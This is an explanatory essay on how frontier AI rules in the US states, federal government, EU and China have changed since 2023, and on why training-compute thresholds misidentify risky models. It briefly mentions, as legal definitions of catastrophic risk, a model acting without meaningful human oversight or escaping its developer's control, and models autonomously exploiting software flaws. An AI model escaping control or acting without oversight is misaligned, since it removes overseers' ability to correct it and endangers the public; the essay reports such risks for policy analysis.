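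Nearly all the quick revisions loosened a rule. As technology improved, the limits on computers and encryption keys became stricter in practice every year because they covered more ordinary products, which gave wealthy companies a growing reason to complain. When progress makes a limit looser instead, as it may with a compute threshold for AI models, the complaints have to come from somebody else, and for steamboats and meat they usually came after people had died.

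## How have testing and disclosure rules for frontier models changed since 2023?

Governments have revised rules for frontier models much faster than earlier governments revised rules for reactors or medical devices. Since 2023, a US president has repealed a federal reporting requirement, New York has rewritten a safety law about three months after its governor signed it, and the European Union has postponed a large part of its AI Act shortly before that part was due to apply. Other rules took effect on schedule and have not changed.

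Most political fights since 2023 have been about how much to require of developers. The proposed requirements range from reporting whatever tests they chose to run, to running specific kinds of tests, to getting official approval before release.

### A federal reporting duty that lasted 448 days

President Biden signed the first binding American rule on frontier models, *Executive Order 14110*, on 30 October 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training or planning to train a model above a compute threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and how it protected the model from theft. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful.

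The order created a duty to share test results (AFP, in Aletihad, 2026) with the government rather than the public. It directed officials to write guidance on good red-team testing, but it set no standard that a model had to meet and gave nobody the power to stop a release.

The Commerce Department collected its first reports by survey in early 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Donald Trump revoked the executive order requiring the reports on 20 January 2025. A finished regulation would probably have lasted a little longer, since the department would normally have had to propose its repeal and invite comments.

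In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let a new federal body, the AI Safety Institute, test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept the arrangement. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI's tests concentrate on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. The voluntary arrangement may have outlasted the compulsory one because the administration could keep it without defending a burden on industry.

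### The mandate that became an invitation

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration came close to requiring government clearance before a model's release. Mondaq attributes the shift to models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that in early May officials were considering a clearance requirement for some models, and that the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs.

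The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, offers a voluntary government review of frontier models that lasts up to 30 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and that a draft from May gave the government 90 days with each model.

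Under the order's review process, the government first develops classified tests of how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that chooses to take part gives officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", though Congress could still create one by statute.

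Officials had 60 days to work out the details. In August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that they had finished, but in September its *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had still not published the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the tests cover or how strict they are, which will make any mistakes harder to find.

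Trump and six technology companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company commits to four layers of checks:

- technical controls, including monitoring of what a model can do during training and after release;
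- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord does not create a common auditor or testing method, and the companies are to develop standards among themselves. One company could hire a strict evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would still be honoring the accord. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a legal definition within 60 days. The new term could outlast the controls, since definitions tend to spread.

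### California's veto and what replaced it

California came closer than any other American state to mandating tests for frontier models when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as an attack with a biological weapon, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

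Under California's SB 1047, a developer would have judged for itself whether to release a model, and the state's attorney general could have sued if that judgement was unreasonable. This was not a licensing law, because no official would have had to approve the release.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it was too broad and took too little account of actual risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the trade group CCIA. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that later state bills emphasised transparency more and liability less, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

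Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Brookings describes this as a choice of transparency over restrictions on what models can do.

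SB 53 requires developers to carry out the testing they promise in their own frameworks, but California cannot decide what they promise. Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. If the company fails to do so, the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. But the company can change its framework to test only its largest models, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

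New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The March 2026 amendment removed the prohibition and replaced most of the text with California's language. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and added an office in its financial regulator to administer the law. Most of the law applies from January 2027.

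Illinois adopted Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. KPMG (2026) describes it as based on the California and New York laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, duties and enforcement nearly identical in all three states, but notes an important addition in Illinois, where large developers must undergo an independent audit from 2028. Advocates had sought this requirement in the earlier laws without success.

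In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that takes many of the same clauses further. The table is based on the sponsors' account in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
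| Publish a safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, meeting federal minimum requirements |
| Test before release | Required | Only as the developer's own plan provides | As in California | As in California | As the plan provides, plus ongoing outside assessment of the largest developers |
| Publish results | Records kept, with access for the attorney general | Summary at release | Summary at release | Summary at release | Summary at release |
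| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | From 2028 | Yearly |
| Stop a release | Developer must not release if the risk is unreasonable | No | No | No | By emergency order |

Lawmakers have copied even individual phrases from SB 53. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a crime such as murder or theft, or escapes its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act repeats these elements almost exactly, and New York lowered its threshold from 100 people to 50. Brian Arthur's model of increasing returns would predict this convergence,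 and the GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks companies are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

Not every state has adopted these duties. Utah's House Bill 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Its sponsor plans to reintroduce it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists Michigan and Massachusetts among the states with similar bills and describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

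Colorado has loosened its AI rules. Its 2024 AI Act required assessments of the risk of discrimination from systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, though it did not target frontier models as such. Lawmakers postponed the act, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado did this while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing, before any court had ruled. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new law removes important testing requirements.

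### Attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to *preempt* these laws (override them with federal law). The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried and failed to include a preemption provision in the annual defence bill that December. Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) quotes Representative Ted Lieu as saying that the provision "was not going to get in".

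Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge these laws and other agencies to withhold some funding from states with "onerous" ones (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order could not itself repeal a state law, so the administration still needed a court or Congress. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a national standard that would displace state laws imposing "undue burdens" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). By the beginning of December 2026, the California, New York and Illinois laws all remained on the books.

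Washington has not formally overridden any state laws, but the campaign still affected state legislation. The letter to Utah helped defeat a disclosure bill, and the lawsuit may have led Colorado to rewrite its law sooner, though Colorado's lawmakers had their own doubts about the law and had already delayed it once.

Congress's most serious attempt at a replacement began on 4 June 2026, when Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, disclose their risk assessments before each release, and pay for a licensed auditor to check them every six months. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The Office of Rep. Lori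 Trahan (2026) described the plan as federalising the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The draft was so broad that it would have gone to as many as eight committees, which would have slowed it down. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that its drafters therefore split it into 11 bills. The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

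The FRONTIER Act would add two things that no state law has. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation* to judge continuously whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional suspension would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if the secretary finds the danger again.

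The bill's emergency power would be more like a recall than a licence, because a company could release its model first and the government would have to justify stopping it afterwards. The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, so they would have no alternative if the standard for an emergency turned out to be too high.

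As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new rules on developers' disclosure of catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. After Democrats won majorities in both houses in the elections of 3 November 2026, Trahan published a new outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

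The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Trahan will have to reintroduce it. The dispute over state regulation will also continue. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the industry representative at a panel on 1 December asked for one consistent national standard. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a federal proposal to freeze state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

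### The European Union made testing compulsory

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations, after ChatGPT made such models famous. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and these duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

The EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, including how they tested the model, and to publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. The Act classes the most capable models as posing *systemic risk*, and Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company that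 ran no tests and said so might comply with a rule that required only disclosure, but it would break Article 55.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these general duties into procedures. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, a signatory decides in advance what level of risk it will accept and tests the model against it. The signatory normally brings in outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably similar to one already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or shortly afterwards in some cases. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so even the strictest Western rule on frontier models does not require a licence.

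The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these duties during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

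The Commission proposed an amending law, known as the Omnibus, in November 2025. It took effect in July 2026 and did not change those dates for frontier models. It delayed the Act's rules for *high-risk systems*, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Those rules require an assessment before the product goes on sale, often by the manufacturer itself, and the technical standards for the assessment were not ready.

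A simple explanation is that Europe kept the rules whose details it had finished. The Code was ready, though only three weeks before the duties applied, and it gave companies a rough idea of what evaluation meant. The people writing standards for high-risk systems had to cover everything from exam grading to border control, and they missed their deadline. Lobbying surely mattered too, but companies also lobbied against the duties for general-purpose models, and those went ahead.

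### China's quick second rule

On 25 November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT, China issued rules on "deep synthesis", which covers technologies such as face-swapping and text generation. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and required providers to label certain synthetic content and register algorithms that could influence public opinion.

By April 2023 the Chinese internet regulator had drafted a second set of rules, aimed at generative AI. The draft required companies' training data and their models' output to be true and accurate, which no developer of language models could have guaranteed. After a month of public comments, the requirement was softened, and under the final Interim Measures providers had to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The measures also exempted models that companies did not offer to the public in China. They took effect on 15 August 2023,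 seven months after the deep-synthesis rules.

In China, services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. In practice, a company registers its model with the regulator before offering its own chatbot to the public, and the registration works much like a licence. A technical document from February 2024 describes how to test the model. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. It draws at least 1,000 of them for the test, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Officials turned much of this into a national standard in 2025.

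The Chinese regulator kept the earlier rules and added the new ones, as American officials had often done with reactors and drugs. It could move quickly because it didn't need to win a vote, and its tests show that a government can make testing before release compulsory within months. But the tests mostly check a model's output for politically forbidden content, discrimination and similar problems, rather than checking whether the model could help build a weapon. They are therefore much weaker evidence about whether such tests catch the dangers that worry lawmakers in California or Brussels.

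### What has happened to each rule

| Rule | What it required | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Report test results to the government | Repeal, January 2025 |
| US agreements on testing before release (2024) | Voluntary government testing | Survival, fit unclear; extended by the June 2026 order |
| White House accord (2026) | Voluntary controls and outside evaluation | Survival, but only two months old |
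| California SB 1047 (2024) | Compulsory assessment; no unreasonably risky release | Vetoed, so it never became a rule |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish a framework and results | Survival, fit unclear |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | At first, no unreasonably risky release; now much like SB 53 | Amendment, March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Much like SB 53, with audits from 2028 | Survival, but audits have not begun |
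| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Risk assessments for systems making important decisions | Amendment amounting to replacement, May 2026 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models (2024) | Compulsory evaluation of the most capable models | Survival, fit unclear |
| EU duties for high-risk systems (2024) | Assessment before sale | Amendment, by delay |
| China's deep-synthesis rules (2022) | Labels and registration | Survival, with newer rules on top |
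| China's Interim Measures (2023) | Security assessment before public release | Survival, with more detailed tests added |

The twelve entries omit the FRONTIER Act because it is still a bill. None of them is a clear case of drift, reinterpretation or entrenchment. The failed attempts to override state laws are not clear evidence of entrenchment either. The Senate's 99–1 vote came before California adopted SB 53, and later opponents mainly objected to states regulating AI development at all, so they were disputing the purpose of the rules rather than how well the rules fit that purpose.

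Lawmakers made most of these changes before the rules took effect. This was true of Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties, and New York rewrote RAISE well before its main duties take effect. In all three cases, few companies had finished paying to comply, and no auditors or officials had built careers on the original version. The main exception is the repeal of Biden's order, which required only a president's signature. These laws may well become harder to change once companies have complied with them for a few years, as medical device rules did.

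### Has disclosure spread while testing stalled?

Since 2023, the United States has broadly moved away from mandatory testing and toward mandatory disclosure. Newsom vetoed a compulsory assessment, New York removed its prohibition on risky releases, Colorado dropped many of its testing duties, and Trump made a draft mandate voluntary. Over the same period, three states adopted public disclosure rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this sequence, arguing that compulsory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

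The EU has required developers of the most capable models to test them since August 2025, and China has required a security assessment since 2023. In the United States, the only federal duty to report test results was repealed, and a Utah bill that dealt mostly with disclosure failed.

Outside checking is growing even in America, so it is too broad to say that testing has stalled there. Illinois will require audits, the accord includes outside evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act would have both. But American lawmakers have so far refused to create a power to hold back a model until somebody accepts the results. Compliance audits are also weaker than they may sound. If a company's framework requires only one easy test and the company always runs it, an auditor checking compliance with that framework should pass the company. The federal bill is meant to address this by setting minimum requirements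 for frameworks and having the verifier judge the risk itself.

Disclosure may have spread because it is a sensible first step, or because it requires little extra work from companies, many of which already published frameworks. If lawmakers are using disclosure to learn what to require, they should add firmer duties as reports come in, but if they chose it because nobody powerful objected, they may stop there. The Illinois audit and the revised FRONTIER Act slightly favour the first explanation, but the audit hasn't started and the bill hasn't passed. In American drug law, a requirement to notify the government eventually became a requirement to get its approval, which is a reason not to treat early disclosure rules as final.

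Three years is too short to tell how durable any of these rules are. If an AI law faced the same 4 to 5 per cent yearly chance of ending or changing substantially that American spending programmes did in their first decade, it would have an 86 to 88 per cent chance of getting through three years. Most rules would therefore survive that long even without special protection. SB 53 has applied for only eleven months. The three state laws are also not independent tests, because New York and Illinois copied much of their text from California's. A flaw in California's definitions would probably appear in the other two laws as well, and all three states might have to fix it.

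## Does a training-compute threshold still pick out the right models?

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a frontier model that could go out of date quickly. According to Mondaq, all three laws define it as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Both thresholds suited the leading models of 2023 fairly well. Developers have since used far more computation in training and learned to get more capability from each operation, so the same thresholds now pick out a different set of models.

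### Why lawmakers chose compute

A law meant to prevent harm from a model has to identify the model before the harm occurs, and preferably before release. Training compute is convenient because a developer can work it out in advance. Training most language models takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per *parameter* (a connection strength that training adjusts) for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta chose both numbers before training began, so it could already tell which threshold the model would cross.

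Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without case-by-case arguments. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), developers have increased their use of compute faster than its price has fallen, so training costs have risen dramatically.

Most importantly, compute tracked ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the "scaling laws" researchers found. As compute and data grow, a model's errors in predicting text shrink at a steady rate, and a model that predicts text better is usually better at practical tasks too. Developers could therefore roughly forecast a model's general ability from its training budget. Forecasting danger is harder because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, ability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is an even less direct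 one.

### Where the two numbers came from

GPT-4 was the obvious reference point for both thresholds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. Biden's 2023 order set its threshold nearly five times higher, which exempted every model then on the market. The EU set its threshold at about half GPT-4's compute. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the Commission said it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

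The threshold in the 2023 American order applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, so its drafters evidently didn't think one number suited every danger.

California's SB 1047 borrowed the 10^26 figure in 2024. Critics objected that compute would get cheaper and the bill would eventually cover ordinary models, so its sponsors added the $100 million cost test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) observes that no research had found models above 10^26 to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters defended the number as a rough way to cover the models that came after GPT-4.

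Eight months after Trump revoked the order, California adopted its 10^26 compute threshold in SB 53, and New York and Illinois later did the same. None of the three states adopted the order's lower threshold for biology. A provisional number from a revoked order is now in three statutes, which is another example of increasing returns. Trump's own 2026 order does not include a compute threshold.

The EU's threshold is less rigid than the American one, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold that it judges capable enough.

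### More models above the threshold

A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model it estimated to be above 10^26. In July 2026, Mondaq still counted only a handful above 10^26.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10^26, under three sets of assumptions:

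| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | Investment levels off once developers finish the data centres already under construction |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | The largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | A single computing cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 |

These figures cover only notable models, and Epoch counts each new base model once, however many versions the developer makes. A law that treated every version as a new model would cover more. Plausible forecasts of the number of models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028 range from about 100 to about 300.

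Growth in hardware explains why the numbers rise so steeply. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A million of them would reach 10^25 operations in about seven hours and 10^26 in about three days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, though about half of it went to serving customers.

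A threshold that covers too many models wastes officials' time and burdens companies nowhere near the frontier. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to spare local firms. The Commission can do this without a new statute, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among its plans for the year. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and that tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

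One fix would be to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, such as at a tenth of its compute. In Epoch's median scenario, only about 11 notable models would come that close to the largest run in 2030. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would qualify, because a rival might finish a bigger run in the meantime, and rivals rarely publish how much compute they use.

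### More ability below the threshold

Better methods cause the opposite problem. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of *a* each year, a level that took 10^26 FLOP at the start takes 10^26 / a^t FLOP after *t* years.

| Years later | Compute needed if a = 3 | Compute needed if a = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
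| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A developer can match the original model while staying under the EU's lower threshold after a little over two years if *a* is 3, or after about 15 months if *a* is 6.

Nobody knows *a* precisely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That makes *a* about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Compounded over three years, the high end gives a gain about 25 times as large as the low end. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of what developers gain from further training. A value of 6 is therefore high but not absurd.

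Other evidence gives similar but equally rough values. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, cites a basic image classifier whose training cost fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. If cheaper hardware explains a fourfold drop, better methods explain the remaining factor of 50, or about 2.7 a year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the six-operations rule. It beat the original GPT-4 on most tests with about a sixth of the compute, 21 months later, which implies an *a* of at least 2.8. None of these figures measures the abilities that worry lawmakers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and *a* could be quite different for those.

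To cover only the most advanced models, lawmakers would need to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. At 4.6-fold a year, 10^26 would become about 10^28 after three years. To cover every model above a fixed level of danger, they would instead need to lower it as methods improve, to 3.7 × 10^24 over the same three years if *a* is 3. The two thresholds would then be more than 2,000-fold apart.

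The laws don't make clear whether a threshold should mark a fixed level of danger or follow the frontier. California's law defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, which suggests a fixed level of danger. Under the EU AI Act, thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", which suggests following the frontier, but the reasons it gives for changing them include both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements are mainly a reason to lower the threshold, and hardware efficiency a reason to raise it.

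### Ability that training compute misses

In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which showed another weakness of compute thresholds. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had more time to think. That computation happens when someone uses the model, so it doesn't count towards a training threshold, even if a user gives the model a hundred times as long to think.

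OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover, and Epoch thinks it was probably below even the EU's threshold.

OpenAI used *reinforcement learning* to train o1 to reason. The model tries many solutions, and the training process rewards the ones that work. Developers add this stage after the initial training on text. Before o1, the later stages took about 1 per cent of a model's training compute, and by 2025 observers put their share at 10 to 20 per cent. Suppose two models each take 5 × 10^25 FLOP of initial training and one then gets another 10 per cent in reinforcement learning. Its total rises only to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but it may be far better than the other model at hard technical problems.

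Caputo argued in early 2025 that regulators had assumed developers would keep making progress by enlarging the initial training run, and that this assumption was about to fail. If it did, the rules would become less effective just as newer and less predictable methods took over. He thought the EU's phrase "cumulative" training compute would cover reasoning models only on a quite broad reading. That seems a little too pessimistic about later training, because an explanatory passage in the AI Act already counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and California's law counts reinforcement learning. But neither law counts the compute a model uses to reason after it is deployed.

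*Distillation* weakens the link further. A developer has a strong model produce many worked answers, then trains a smaller model to imitate them. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model R1, to train several smaller models that other companies had already built. One with 32 billion parameters beat o1-mini on several mathematics tests. Initially training that model had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, and the distillation added almost nothing to that. New York legislators tried to address this in the bill they passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, but distilling a small model can cost far less.

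A big training run also doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI used more data for Grok 4's initial training than any developer had before, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Other companies were spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods. A company could use 10^27 FLOP on experiments, then apply what it learned to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would fall below the American threshold.

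### Nobody outside can check the count

Most leading developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch considers only nine of its 33 estimates high-precision. It inferred many of the others from test scores, which is a little circular, since the point of measuring compute was to predict ability.

When Epoch checked this method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10^24, so the estimate put the model on the wrong side of the EU's threshold. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models. It thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so outsiders could not tell whether the American definition covered it. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch could not rule out that they were above it.

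Regulators such as the EU's AI Office can now demand the actual figure, but they first need a reason to ask, and they need to agree with the company on how to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several open questions about counting. One is whether to include repeated work, since training runs often fail partway and restart from an earlier point. If a company's successful run took 7 × 10^25 FLOP and it had to repeat work worth 4 × 10^25, its model is above the American threshold only if the repeated work counts. States could answer differently, and a company near the threshold has an incentive to choose the lower count.

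If a model keeps learning while people use it, most of what it does could count as training. It is also unclear how the rules should treat a small model designed by a larger one that they cover. Officials could settle both questions, but they would have to keep settling such questions as methods change.

### What happens when a legal proxy fails

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* compares compute thresholds to earlier laws that relied on a measurable proxy and stopped working when the technology changed. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which added royalties to the price of digital recorders. Congress expected people to copy music onto digital tape, so it wrote a detailed definition that left out computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player in 1998, a court held that the Act didn't cover the device because it copied music from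 a computer. In under six years, the law had stopped serving its main purpose.

Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when its law on self-driving cars defined them so broadly that it also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature soon had to replace the law to avoid effectively banning most new models.

Companies can also design around a proxy. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to fall within the limits and kept selling them there. The Commerce Department extended the restrictions to cover the modified chips a year later.

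The article concludes that a compute threshold will soon cover both too much and too little, as computer export limits did. As with older technical limits, covering too much is likely to draw more complaints than covering too little. Carmakers and buyers would have noticed immediately that Nevada's rule covered too much, whereas everyone who made or owned an MP3 player benefited from a music law that failed to cover the devices.

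### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) replies to the AI researcher Sara Hooker's argument that such thresholds could quickly become obsolete. It concedes some of her points but objects that she misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which should only be used to identify models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* agrees that nobody should base a high-stakes decision, such as whether to allow a release, on compute alone.

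Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes this as a two-stage system, in which compute selects the models and tests then show which of them are dangerous, much as doctors use cheap screening tests to decide which patients to examine further. A false alarm matters little if the second test is good. This largely answers the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, at least while officials have the staff to test them all.

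Using a compute threshold only to select models for closer assessment doesn't answer the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because the models it misses never reach that assessment. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. The American state laws have no equivalent, and they leave the assessment mostly to the company itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends pairing any threshold with a way to update it, but updates can't fix the problem if models trained with the same compute differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

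### Revenue, capability or the company itself

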